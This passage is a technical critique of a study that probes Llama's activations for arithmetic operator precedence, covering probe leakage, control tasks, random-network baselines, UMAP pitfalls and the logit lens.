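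Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues report 100%, but they may have trained the probe on a narrower set of expressions than the full dataset. The paper illustrates the task with (2+3)\*4 and (2\*3)+4, which both have brackets on the left. If every expression had this form, the left operator would always be evaluated first. Operator identity then wouldn't help the probe, and any trace of an earlier closing bracket would be enough for a perfect score. A small test set could also explain the result. With 20 test tokens, a probe whose true accuracy is 11/12 scores 100% about 18% of the time.

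The filter on correct answers is another possibility, but it would have to remove almost every prompt from one of the two conflicting templates. If ten prompts of the form 3 × (4 + 5) survived, a random split would have a $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, chance of keeping them all out of the test set. Some probably did survive, because the study uses 2\*(3+4)= as its example in another experiment that was also limited to correct answers.

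Alternatively, the probe may have received both operator vectors together. The paper describes the probe's input as the "activation vectors associated with operator tokens in the prompt", without specifying whether they were combined. The right operator's prefix contains the left operator and every bracket opened so far, so the two vectors together are enough to determine the order in all six templates.

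Finally, the conflict disappears if the tokeniser treats "\*(" as a single token. If ")\*" and ")+" are also single tokens, a probe could separate the operators in (2+3)\*4 and (2\*3)+4 before any attention layer.

The paper doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but the tokenised prompts and the number of test vectors from each template would probably be enough to tell.

### Identical vectors in training and test data

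A random 80/20 split creates another problem, because many of the vectors are identical. The prefix ending at the first operator contains one of nine digits and one of four operators, with or without an opening bracket before them, so that operator has at most 72 distinct vectors. If the probe set included all 4,401 correctly answered prompts, a random split would put copies of nearly all these vectors in both the training and test data.

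The second operator has more possible prefixes, at most 1,944 (81 pairs of digits × four pairs of operators × six templates). None of them includes the third operand, so 3 + 4 × 5 and 3 + 4 × 6 have identical vectors at both operators.

If all prompts use the same spacing, there are at most 2,016 distinct vectors. A linear probe has 3,073 parameters, so it may be able to memorise a label for each prefix. Whether it does depends on how the vectors are arranged and how strongly the fitting procedure penalises large weights. A probe that only memorised labels could still score well on the test set because most of the test vectors also appear in the training set.

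Other arithmetic studies have tried to avoid this kind of leak. *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) took its probe data from expressions with five to eight additions and subtractions, each of which could produce several data points. It split the data by problem, with 203 problems for training and 51 for testing, so no expression appeared in both sets. This isn't sufficient for operator tokens, since different expressions can share a prefix. Splitting by first operand keeps shared prefixes out of the two sets, because every prefix contains that number. For example, the experimenter could train on expressions that begin with 1 to 7 and test on those that begin with 8 or 9.

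### Reading the vector at the equals sign

A probe at "=" avoids the 11/12 limit because the model can attend to the whole expression there. Each expression now gives one vector, and the natural label is whether the right-hand operator is evaluated first. However, the probe can still combine the cues itself.

Four yes-or-no features, each coded as 1 or 0, are enough to determine the evaluation order. Let $L$ be 1 if the left operator is + or −, and let $H$ be 1 if the right operator is × or ÷. Let $P_L$ be 1 if brackets enclose the left pair of numbers, and let $P_R$ be 1 if they enclose the right pair. The right operator goes first exactly when

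$$L + H - 1.5 - 3P_L + 3P_R > 0$$

| Expression | $L$ | $H$ | $P_L$ | $P_R$ | Score | Goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 × 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | right |
| 3 × 4 + 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | left |
| (3 + 4) × 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2.5 | left |
| 3 + (4 × 5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | right |
| (3 × 4) + 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4.5 | left |
| 3 × (4 + 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | right |
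| 10 − 4 + 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | left |
| 8 ÷ 4 × 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | left |

Without brackets, the right operator goes first only if it has higher precedence than the left one, which requires both $L$ and $H$ to be 1. The bracket terms are large enough to override this rule in either direction. The formula also works for operators of equal precedence, as the last two rows show.

The left side of the formula is a weighted sum of the four features. If the vector at "=" records these features along separate directions, a linear probe can learn the weights and predict the evaluation order perfectly. A probe at "=" could therefore reach 100% accuracy, even on a clean split of all six templates, if the model had only copied information about the operators and brackets to that position.

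Layout information reaches the last token of a prompt fairly early. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes on the last token of addition prompts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. One probe classified sums by whether the larger number came first, the smaller number came first, or a number was added to itself. On two-digit sums, its accuracy was near chance in the shallowest layers and peaked after about ten layers. On four-digit sums, which were not in its training data, accuracy peaked after about 14 layers. Probes for carries and for the size of the sum were most accurate later, at around layers 16 to 20.

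Yan calls the first of these signals formula structure, but it differs somewhat from the layout in the precedence formula. All the prompts contained a single plus sign, and the three categories depend on comparing two numbers, which may take more layers than copying a bracket. The order in which the signals appear still suggests a test, in which an experimenter trains separate probes at "=" for $L$, $H$, $P_L$ and $P_R$ and finds the layer where each becomes decodable. If evaluation order becomes decodable in the same layer as the last of the four, the probe may just be combining them. If it becomes decodable several layers later, the four features probably aren't stored in a form that a linear probe can combine, and the model has more likely done further computation.

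### Testing for memorisation with random labels

The simplest baseline is the same classifier, a logistic regression, trained on surface features instead of the model's vectors, with the same split. The experimenter encodes each token's operator and earlier brackets as ones and zeros. If the probe on the vectors does no better than this baseline, its accuracy is no evidence that the vectors encode anything beyond those features. The baseline doesn't require running the model, but it tests only for shortcuts that the experimenter thinks of.

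Control tasks address memorisation more generally. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

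| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are similarly accurate on real tags, but the neural network is much better at memorising. The linear probe can memorise too, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

This recipe wouldn't work unchanged for operator tokens, because there are only four operators and a linear probe can easily learn four random labels. The probe would score 100% on the control task whether or not the model represented precedence. The random labels should instead depend on the prefix, so that every "3 + 4 ×" gets one label and every "3 + 5 ×" gets another. Similarly, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) assign random labels to pairs or triples of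 tokens when the property they are probing depends on two or three consecutive tokens.

The control task measures how much the random split leaks when its labels are assigned by prefix. If the probe scores well above 50% on random labels, its 100% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that it learned a rule. If the data are split by first operand, no test prefix occurs in training, and accuracy on the control task should fall to chance. Hewitt and Liang also found that smaller training sets made part-of-speech probes more selective, presumably because learning a general rule takes fewer examples than memorizing a list. A precedence probe that needs only a few dozen expressions is therefore more convincing than one that needs thousands.

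Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the random control task can be trivial and unlike real language, since the best model for it is a pure memoriser. This matters less for operator tokens, where memorisation is the main worry. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as on the probe, which complicates comparisons between layers.

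Hewitt and Liang saw this in ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which also makes memorisation easier. The same effect could distort a comparison of operator vectors before and after attention.

Another kind of control shuffles the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between the states and the labels. The real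 probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

For evaluation order, shuffling labels among tokens at the same position would show whether a probe does more than tell left from right. This control doesn't work if the shuffle holds all the surface features fixed. Tokens that share a position, operator and earlier brackets also share a label, apart from the ambiguous × at the start of an expression. Shuffling identical labels changes nothing, so the control probe would score the same as the real one even if the model represented evaluation order explicitly.

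By contrast, a weighted sum of the input can't produce some properties, such as parity, which is whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), linear probes for parity reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. A linear probe can't compute parity from separate records of the individual symbols, so the network must have done at least part of the computation.

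### Comparing the model with random networks

A trained model's vectors may support a probe simply because any transformer passes information from one token to the next. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend testing for this with random networks. Their title refers to an experiment in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. To avoid similar errors, they repeat the whole probing procedure on $B$ copies of the network with random weights and calculate

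$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model from 2018, with 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. They point out that the other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

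The most useful comparison would keep Llama's embeddings and randomise the attention weights. Random attention still mixes in values from earlier tokens, so some information about brackets would reach the operator tokens, and a probe might do well on the bracketed templates. Méloux and colleagues made a similar comparison on Pythia-160m, a small language model, using probes that predict a place's location from its name. Their test is closely parallel to the precedence probe, since the operator's identity is also in the embedding. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Probes on the random layers explained about 38%, and probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the random ones.

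If the probe predicts evaluation order better from Llama than from its randomised copies, training has made a difference. But trained attention might only record brackets more cleanly than random attention does, and the probe, rather than Llama, could still be applying the rule.

### Testing whether the probe transfers

A stricter test is to train the probe on some templates and evaluate it on others. Suppose the experimenter trains it on activations at "=" from the four bracketed templates. The right operator is applied first in two of them and the left operator in the other two, and × and + are equally likely to be applied first. The brackets predict the label perfectly and operator rank doesn't help, so nothing in the training data would lead a probe that relies on surface features to learn about rank.

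The experimenter then tests the probe on 3 + 4 × 5 and 3 × 4 + 5. A probe that learned only about brackets gives both expressions the same answer and scores 50%. If the model represents "the right operator goes first" the same way whether brackets or precedence is the reason, the probe should score close to 100%. A low score wouldn't rule out a representation of evaluation order, since the model might use separate representations for expressions with and without brackets.

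This test works better at "=" than at the operator tokens. The text up to the multiplication sign is "3 ×" in both 3 × (4 + 5) and 3 × 4 + 5, but the correct label for × is "second" with the parentheses and "first" without them. A probe on the operator tokens can therefore label at most three of the four operators correctly, even if the model represents precedence perfectly.

Another option is to train the probe on + and × and test it on − and ÷. When the label is evaluation order, only unbracketed test expressions are informative, because a probe that relies on brackets would also succeed on the new operators. Yan ran a similar test with probes that predict a digit of the answer. A probe trained on addition reached about 90% accuracy on subtraction and 80% on multiplication, compared with 10% for guessing, so these models can share representations across operations.

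Transfer to − and ÷ would still leave open whether the model or the probe combines the ranks with the positions of the operators. A prompt that redefines precedence can address this. Let $R$ be 1 if the prompt says to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing, and 0 if it states the usual rule. In unbracketed expressions that mix the two ranks, the right operator goes first when exactly one of $R$ and $H$ is 1:

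| Stated rule | Expression | $R$ | $H$ | Goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3 × 4 + 5 | 0 | 0 | left |
| Usual | 3 + 4 × 5 | 0 | 1 | right |
| Reversed | 3 × 4 + 5 | 1 | 0 | right |
| Reversed | 3 + 4 × 5 | 1 | 1 | left |

No weighted sum $uR + vH + b$ can be positive in both "right" rows and negative in both "left" rows. Adding the sums for the two "right" rows would give $u + v + 2b > 0$, while adding those for the two "left" rows would give $u + v + 2b < 0$. If the model's vector only records $R$ and $H$ along separate directions, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four cases correctly, or 75%. To do better on new operands, the probe needs a vector in which the network has already combined the rule with the operators.

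Random layers can also combine features by accident, so this test needs the same comparison with random networks. It also requires a model that follows the new rule, so the experimenter should check the model's answers before probing.

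## Reading a two-dimensional projection of operator tokens

A probe tests one property at a time, and the experimenter has to choose the labels before fitting it. A two-dimensional projection draws each vector as a point without using labels, so it can reveal groupings that nobody thought to test for. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues projected their operator tokens using UMAP and took the result as a sign that attention encodes operator precedence. The strength of that evidence depends on how UMAP places the points and which prompts were included.

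### How UMAP draws the picture

UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) first links each vector to its nearest neighbours, then arranges points on the page so that linked points end up close together.

To build the links, UMAP finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each vector $x_i$, using distances $d_{ij}$ in the original space. It sets $\rho_i$ to the distance of the closest neighbour that isn't an exact copy, and gives each neighbour a weight:

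$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{-\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right), \qquad \sum_{j} w_{ij} = \log_2 k$$

UMAP sets $\sigma_i$ separately for each vector so that the weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The closest neighbour has a weight of 1, and the weights of the others fall with distance. The weight from $i$ to $j$ can differ from the weight from $j$ to $i$, so UMAP merges them into a single link strength, $\mu_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij}w_{ji}$. If the two weights were independent probabilities, this would be the chance that at least one of the links exists.

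In the second stage, each vector gets a point $y_i$ on the page. UMAP measures the closeness of two points by

$$\nu_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\,\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^{2b}}$$

and moves the points to reduce the mismatch between closeness and link strength:

$$\sum_{i<j} \left[ \mu_{ij} \log\frac{\mu_{ij}}{\nu_{ij}} + (1-\mu_{ij}) \log\frac{1-\mu_{ij}}{1-\nu_{ij}} \right]$$

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. To save time, UMAP applies the push to a random sample of points at each step, so the picture changes from run to run.

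The user mainly controls two settings. The neighbour count $k$ sets the scale of the structure that UMAP emphasises. A low count brings out fine detail but can break the data into fragments and make random variation look like clusters. The minimum distance sets how tightly points can pack in the plot. It determines $a$ and $b$ but doesn't affect the links, and McInnes and colleagues call it "essentially aesthetic". In umap-learn, the developers' Python package, the defaults are 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1 (*UMAP API Guide*).

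### What the picture preserves

The link weights don't preserve absolute distances. If every distance within a group of vectors grew tenfold, $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ would too, and the weights would stay the same. A tight group and a loose one can therefore look equally large in the projection.

Gaps between groups are unreliable for a similar reason. Suppose each vector in two groups of 50 has its 15 nearest neighbours in its own group. Moving the groups ten times farther apart changes none of the links, so the links don't encode the distance between the groups. The space between the groups in the projection must come from the starting positions and the repulsion.

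The axes have no specific meaning either. McInnes and colleagues recommend linear methods such as principal component analysis (PCA) when interpretability is critical. PCA projects vectors onto the directions in which they vary most, so each plotted coordinate is a weighted sum of the vector's original numbers.

Coenen and Pearce, in *Understanding UMAP*, likewise advise readers to ignore cluster sizes and distrust the distances between clusters. The developers are more optimistic and list meaningful distances between clusters as one of the method's goals in umap-learn's *Frequently Asked Questions*. UMAP may come closer to that goal when many links run between groups, but without any links it has no basis for setting the distances between them. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers often interpret distances between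 clusters in projections that don't preserve them.

Projections preserve local neighbourhoods better, though how much better is disputed. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, tested UMAP on gene-activity data from individual cells. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest in the UMAP plot. The average dissimilarity was consistently above 0.7, and a dissimilarity of 0.7 means the two sets share only about 14 cells. They also merged two datasets by two different methods. Both methods mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but UMAP showed one result as well mixed and the other as separate. Chari and Pachter conclude that such plots are counterproductive even for exploration.

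Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agree that the distances are distorted but defend the groupings. In their tests, more than 90% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in a UMAP plot were of the same type as the cell, compared with less than 62% for two-dimensional PCA. However, fewer than 40% of those UMAP neighbours were among the cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original data. A point's neighbours in the plot are therefore often from the right group but not its true nearest neighbours. The original researchers had derived the cell types by clustering, which could have favoured UMAP, but simulated data with known classes led to the same conclusion.

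Lause and colleagues also found that the cell types looked much more compact and separate in the two-dimensional plots than they were in the original data. They recommend using the plots to form hypotheses and testing them in the original space. This seems the right standard for operator tokens too, particularly since their vectors contain far more exact duplicates than gene-activity data normally does.

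A plot without visible clusters is also weak evidence that the clusters don't exist. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) describes earlier work in which t-SNE, an older method closely related to UMAP, failed to show real clusters even after reasonable tuning.

### The study's projection

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues projected the operator vectors from layer 0 twice, once before attention and once after. They used a curated set of correctly answered prompts that varied only in the type and position of the operators. Each point's label gives the operator's position, its name and its place in the evaluation order. In "2\*(3+4)=", the multiplication is "1m2" because it comes first in the expression but second in the evaluation order, and the addition is "2p1".

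After attention, operators with the same position and evaluation order lay near each other. The paper describes this as separation by position and "precedence", but the last digit of the label records evaluation order. The paper doesn't report the number of points, the UMAP settings or the random seed.

Some separation between operator vectors is guaranteed after attention. Before attention, the operator tokens have at most four distinct vectors if the tokeniser treats each operator the same way throughout. After attention, almost any difference in the prefix can change an operator's vector. A model with random attention weights would also go from a few distinct vectors to many.

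UMAP is also poorly suited to the vectors before attention. If the data contain 16 copies of the same "+" vector, all 15 neighbours of each copy can be at distance zero. Every weight is then 1, so the weights add up to 15 instead of $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$, and no value of $\sigma_i$ can correct this. According to the umap-learn documentation, identical points can land in different regions of the plot when duplicates outnumber the neighbour count. Several clusters of "+" before attention could therefore all represent a single vector. umap-learn can remove duplicates first, but only four points would remain.

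A two-dimensional plot can distort the distances between even four operator embeddings. If all four were equally far apart, the plot could not show it, because a plane can hold at most three equidistant points. The best compromise is a square, which places each operator closer to two of the others than to the third. In two of the three possible arrangements, × would appear next to ÷ even though it was no closer to ÷ than to the other operators in the original space. A table of the six pairwise distances avoids this problem.

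The plot of vectors after attention may not contain many distinct points either. If "varied only in the type and position of operators" means that the three numbers stayed fixed, the six templates and four operator pairs give 24 prompts and 48 operator tokens. These tokens have at most 32 distinct prefixes, and so at most 32 distinct vectors. With UMAP's default of 15 neighbours, each vector would count nearly half of the others as neighbours. McInnes and colleagues advise care with fewer than 500 samples.

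The choice of labels creates a further difficulty. In the bracketed templates, an operator's position and evaluation order together correspond exactly to the arrangement of brackets in its prefix:

| Prefix ($\circ$ is any operator) | Position | Goes | Brackets so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a\ \circ$ | left | first | one open |
| $a\ \circ$ | left | second | none |
| $a \circ (b\ \circ$ | right | first | one open |
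| $(a \circ b)\ \circ$ | right | second | one opened and closed |

A model that encoded only position and brackets would therefore produce the reported clusters on these templates. If the tokeniser merges "\*(" into one token, "1m2" could be separated from the other points even before attention.

### A toy layer with no precedence rule

A small example shows how attention can produce this pattern without representing precedence. Each token has a vector of two numbers. Digits are (0, 0), + is (1, 0) and × is (−1, 0). An opening bracket is (0, 3) and a closing bracket is (0, −9), values that keep the arithmetic simple.

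If all the queries and keys are zero, each token attends equally to every token in its prefix, including itself. If the value also keeps only the second number of each vector, the layer averages the second numbers in the prefix and adds the result to the operator's own vector. For the + in $(a+b)\times c$, the prefix has three tokens and the average is 3/3 = 1.

| Operator token | Average over prefix | Vector after attention | Goes |
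|---|---|---|---|
| + in $(a+b)\times c$ | 3/3 = 1 | (1, 1) | first |
| × in $(a+b)\times c$ | (3 − 9)/6 = −1 | (−1, −1) | second |
| + in $a+b\times c$ | 0/2 = 0 | (1, 0) | second |
| × in $a+b\times c$ | 0/4 = 0 | (−1, 0) | first |

The two plus signs had the same vector before attention and now have different ones because the layer averaged the brackets. The layer did not compute which addition goes first, though an observer who coloured the points by evaluation order might conclude that it did.

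A linear probe would do well on this layer. Both operators that are evaluated first lie above the line $y = x/2$, and both that are evaluated second lie below it. Across all six templates with + and ×, the same line correctly classifies 11 of the 12 kinds of operator token, which is the most that the causal mask allows. However, the layer has no ranking of the two operators. If their vectors were swapped, the line $y = -x/2$ would work equally well.

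The toy layer can also reproduce the clusters that Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues report. In the four bracketed templates, the second number depends only on position and evaluation order:

| | Goes first | Goes second |
|---|---|---|
| Left operator | 1 | 0 |
| Right operator | 0.6 | −1 |

Moving the embeddings of + and × closer together, to (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), makes these four values account for most of the distance between points. The points then form four clusters, one for each combination of position and order.

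Expressions without brackets help distinguish the effect of evaluation order from that of brackets. In the toy layer, all their operators have a second number of 0, regardless of evaluation order. In a real model, we can compare the distances from the × in 3 + 4 × 5 to the + in 3 × (4 + 5) and to the + in 3 × 4 + 5. All three are right-hand operators, and both plus signs follow a multiplication. If evaluation order dominates the distances, the × should be closer to the + in 3 × (4 + 5), since both are evaluated first. If brackets dominate, it should be closer to the + in 3 × 4 + 5, since neither is in brackets.

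### What each pattern would show

Most clusters in a picture of operator tokens have explanations that don't involve precedence.

| Tokens that lie together | What this would show |
|---|---|
| The same operator | The operator's embedding still dominates the vector |
| The same position | Attention added something that differs with the length or content of the prefix |
| The same brackets so far | Attention brought in information about brackets |
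| The same evaluation order, in bracketed expressions only | Nothing beyond position and brackets |
| The same evaluation order, with and without brackets | The vector combines information about operators and brackets |
| × with ÷, and + with −, with position and brackets fixed | The vectors may reflect precedence rank |

If operator tokens clustered by evaluation order across bracketed and unbracketed expressions, that would be a stronger result than a successful probe. Clusters appear only if evaluation order accounts for much of the distance between vectors, whereas a probe can find a faint direction in vectors that mostly represent other things. If the plot separates the × in 3 × 4 + 5 from the × in 3 × (4 + 5), the cause is a difference in tokenisation or a fault in the projection, because the text up to the × is the same and a left-to-right model computes the vector from that text alone.

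Unbracketed expressions with all combinations of operators allow a sharper test. The right-hand operator goes first in 3 + 4 × 5 but second in 3 + 4 + 5, 3 × 4 × 5 and 3 × 4 + 5. Suppose the vector at the right-hand operator were just a contribution from the left operator plus a contribution from the right operator. The average vectors for the four cases would then form a parallelogram. Clustering by evaluation order requires three corners to lie together and the fourth to lie apart, which no parallelogram can do. The experimenter can therefore compute

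$$\Delta = (\mu_{+\times} - \mu_{++}) - (\mu_{\times\times} - \mu_{\times+})$$

where $\mu_{+\times}$ is the average vector at a × that follows a +, and so on. Simple addition makes $\Delta$ zero. A non-zero $\Delta$ isn't conclusive, because × and + have different queries and may attend to their prefixes differently for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. It would be more persuasive if − and ÷ gave a $\Delta$ in the same direction.

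If the projection reflects precedence itself, × and ÷ should form one cluster and + and − another when position and brackets are held fixed. These clusters should stay the same when brackets reverse the evaluation order. But four operators can form two pairs in only three ways, so the right pairing would appear by chance a third of the time. It might also reflect the similar meanings of × and ÷.

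Additional operators can help with both problems. In Python, the remainder operator "%" and whole-number division "//" have the same rank as multiplication, so they should group with × and ÷. The left-shift operator "<<" is particularly useful because it multiplies by a power of two (3 << 2 is 12) but ranks below addition (1 + 2 << 3 is 24). The grouping probably reflects meaning if "<<" lies near ×, while rank is the better explanation if "<<" lies beyond + and − from ×. The experimenter should first confirm that the model gives correct answers for these operators, since it can't be expected to place an operator whose rank it hasn't learned.

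### Grammatical states in small subspaces

A grammar can encode precedence by defining an expression as a sum of terms and a term as a product of factors. Under this grammar, 3 + 4 × 5 contains the term 4 × 5, but 3 + 4 is not a unit. A language model could represent precedence by tracking these categories, which would give it the information it needs to group the expression correctly.

Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, prove that transformers can represent such categories. For grammars whose trees have a fixed depth $d$, they construct a transformer with $d$ blocks, followed by $5d + 7$ feedforward layers, that predicts which words can come next. In each block, attention gathers the parts of a phrase, and the feedforward network looks up the category they form. Each category has its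 own coordinate in the residual stream, so a linear probe can separate them. Short arithmetic expressions have bounded depth, but their grammar would need some rewriting to fit the proof, which requires all the rules for a category to have the same length.

This result shows what weights could do, but the construction differs greatly from Llama. Its attention depends only on position, omits the softmax, and uses a separate head for every possible tree shape. It also gives each grammatical state its own coordinate, whereas trained models are thought to pack more features into a vector than it has dimensions. Nandakumar and colleagues do not establish how ordinary training would lead to such a representation.

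The closest evidence from trained models that they discuss comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained 12-layer transformers on artificial grammars that produced strings of up to 729 tokens. Linear probes recovered the grammatical categories from the final layers. Those models were trained only on the grammars, so we can't infer from the result whether a general language model represents arithmetic this way. The probes also used the final layers, whereas the Llama projection shows layer 0. In a bottom-up construction, the category for 4 × 5 can appear only once the model has processed the 5, so a projection of the operator tokens would miss it.

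Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) report in *Transformers learn factored representations* that transformers trained to predict the next token represent separate factors of their data in orthogonal subspaces. This can take far fewer dimensions than representing each combination of factors independently. For example, four operators, two positions and three bracket states make 24 combinations, which need 23 dimensions if each has its own independent point, but only 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 if the three factors are represented separately. If Llama does something similar, its operator vectors would cluster by combinations of these factors, and a linear probe could still combine the factors to predict evaluation order.

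UMAP can easily miss structure in a small subspace because it measures distance across the whole vector. Suppose one coordinate differs by 1 between high-ranking and low-ranking operators, and all 3,072 coordinates also vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A linear probe would separate the ranks almost perfectly, since the gap is ten standard deviations wide. But two vectors of the same rank would typically be 7.84 apart, and two of different ranks 7.90 apart. That difference is smaller than the ordinary variation between pairs, so the nearest neighbours would include many vectors of the wrong rank, and UMAP would probably show one mixed cloud.

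### Checks on the original vectors

The experimenter should start by keeping one copy of each distinct vector. Subtracting the vector before attention from the one after it isolates what attention added. The separation between two classes $A$ and $B$ can then be measured directly:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_A^2 + s_B^2)}$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the average vector of class $A$, and $s_A^2$ is the average squared distance of its members from $\mu_A$. Chari and Pachter make a related comparison of distances within and between cell types. A visible gap in the plot combined with a low $S$ suggests that UMAP exaggerated the gap. A low $S$ doesn't rule out a narrow direction like the one in the example above, where $S$ is only about 0.03.

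A linear projection can find such a direction, and its axes have a definite meaning. For example, the experimenter can use half of the data to find the direction from the average + vector to the average × vector, with position and brackets held fixed. A second axis can run from prefixes without brackets to prefixes with an open bracket. The experimenter then plots only the other half of the data, along with − and ÷, which were not used to choose the axes. If the first axis represents rank, ÷ should land near × and − near +, and brackets should move the points only along the second axis.

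Plotting the vectors used to fit the axes would prove little, because an axis fitted in 3,072 dimensions can show a clean gap between meaningless classes, much as a probe can memorise labels. The half of the data used to fit the axes and the half used for the plot should also have different first operands, so that they share no prefixes.

Shuffling the labels shows how large a separation can arise by chance. It changes $S$ and any fitted axis, but only the colours in a UMAP plot, because UMAP normally ignores labels. For evaluation order, the experimenter should shuffle labels among distinct prefixes and rerun the whole analysis. For precedence rank, all copies of an operator must keep the same label, which leaves few possible shuffles. Four operators in two pairs allow only three groupings, so even a perfect result can't have a $p$-value below 1/3. Seven operators split into four and three,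 such as Python's \*, /, // and %, which share a rank, and the lower-ranked +, − and <<, allow 35 groupings, so the smallest possible $p$-value is about 0.03.

An experimenter who still wants a UMAP picture should also show repeated runs with several seeds and neighbour counts. McInnes and colleagues compare runs by shifting, rotating and rescaling one picture to match another as closely as possible, then measuring the remaining distances between corresponding points. A cluster that appears under only one seed or setting isn't worth interpreting. The software version also matters, because umap-learn's *Source code for umap.umap_* warns that a future default will produce different layouts.

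## Checking which partial result the model computes

A model that works out 3 + 4 × 5 in steps gets a partial result of 20 if it follows precedence and 7 if it goes from left to right. Finding either number inside the model would be more direct evidence of evaluation order than decoding a label at an operator, because the model has to carry out one of the two operations to get that number.

In "3 + 4 × 5 =", the causal mask means the 20 can appear only at the 5 or later, because earlier positions have no access to the 5. The obvious place to look is "=", where the model predicts its answer. The 7 can appear earlier, since the model can add 3 and 4 before it reads the ×. Finding a 7 at the 4 is therefore not evidence of left-to-right evaluation, though finding one at "=" might be.

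### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's output matrix to the vector from a middle layer instead of the last one. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives the resulting probabilities as

$$P^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W_U \operatorname{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, norm is the normalisation that the model applies before its output matrix, and $W_U$ is that matrix. At the last layer, the formula reproduces the model's actual output, which gives the experimenter an easy check on the code. For "3 + 4 * 5 =", the pattern to look for is a layer where "20" has the highest logit, followed by a later one where "23" overtakes it.

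Some descriptions omit the normalisation, including the formula in *LLM Microscope* (2025). Llama's normalisation first divides the vector by its overall size, which doesn't affect the ranking of tokens. It then multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by its own learned weight, which can change the ranking. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues mention only the output matrix, so anyone repeating their test needs to check whether they also applied the normalisation.

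The lens can also miss a number that is there. A middle layer may store 20 in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode correctly, since training normally applies that matrix only to the last layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that the top-ranked tokens in early layers are hard to trust for this reason. The tuned lens, a common remedy, learns a separate linear translation for each layer and applies it before the output matrix. However, those translations are trained to match the model's final prediction, so they could favour 23 over the 20 the experimenter is looking for.

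Even a clear reading doesn't show what the model does with the number. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers can overwrite the top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never rank first.

### Intermediate results in 63.6% of prompts

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 4,401 prompts that the model answered correctly. They accepted number words as well as digits, so "twelve" counted as 12. The intermediate result was the top token at some point in 2,799 prompts, or 63.6%. It appeared between layers 16 and 27, most often around layers 18 and 19. For example, they show 12 appearing before the final answer for "(8 + 4) \* 2 =".

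It isn't clear how strict this test was. The method section describes looking for the intermediate result among the ten highest-ranked tokens, but the results section describes it as the top token. With 28 layers, checking the top ten tokens at each layer gives any small number 280 chances to appear, rather than 28.

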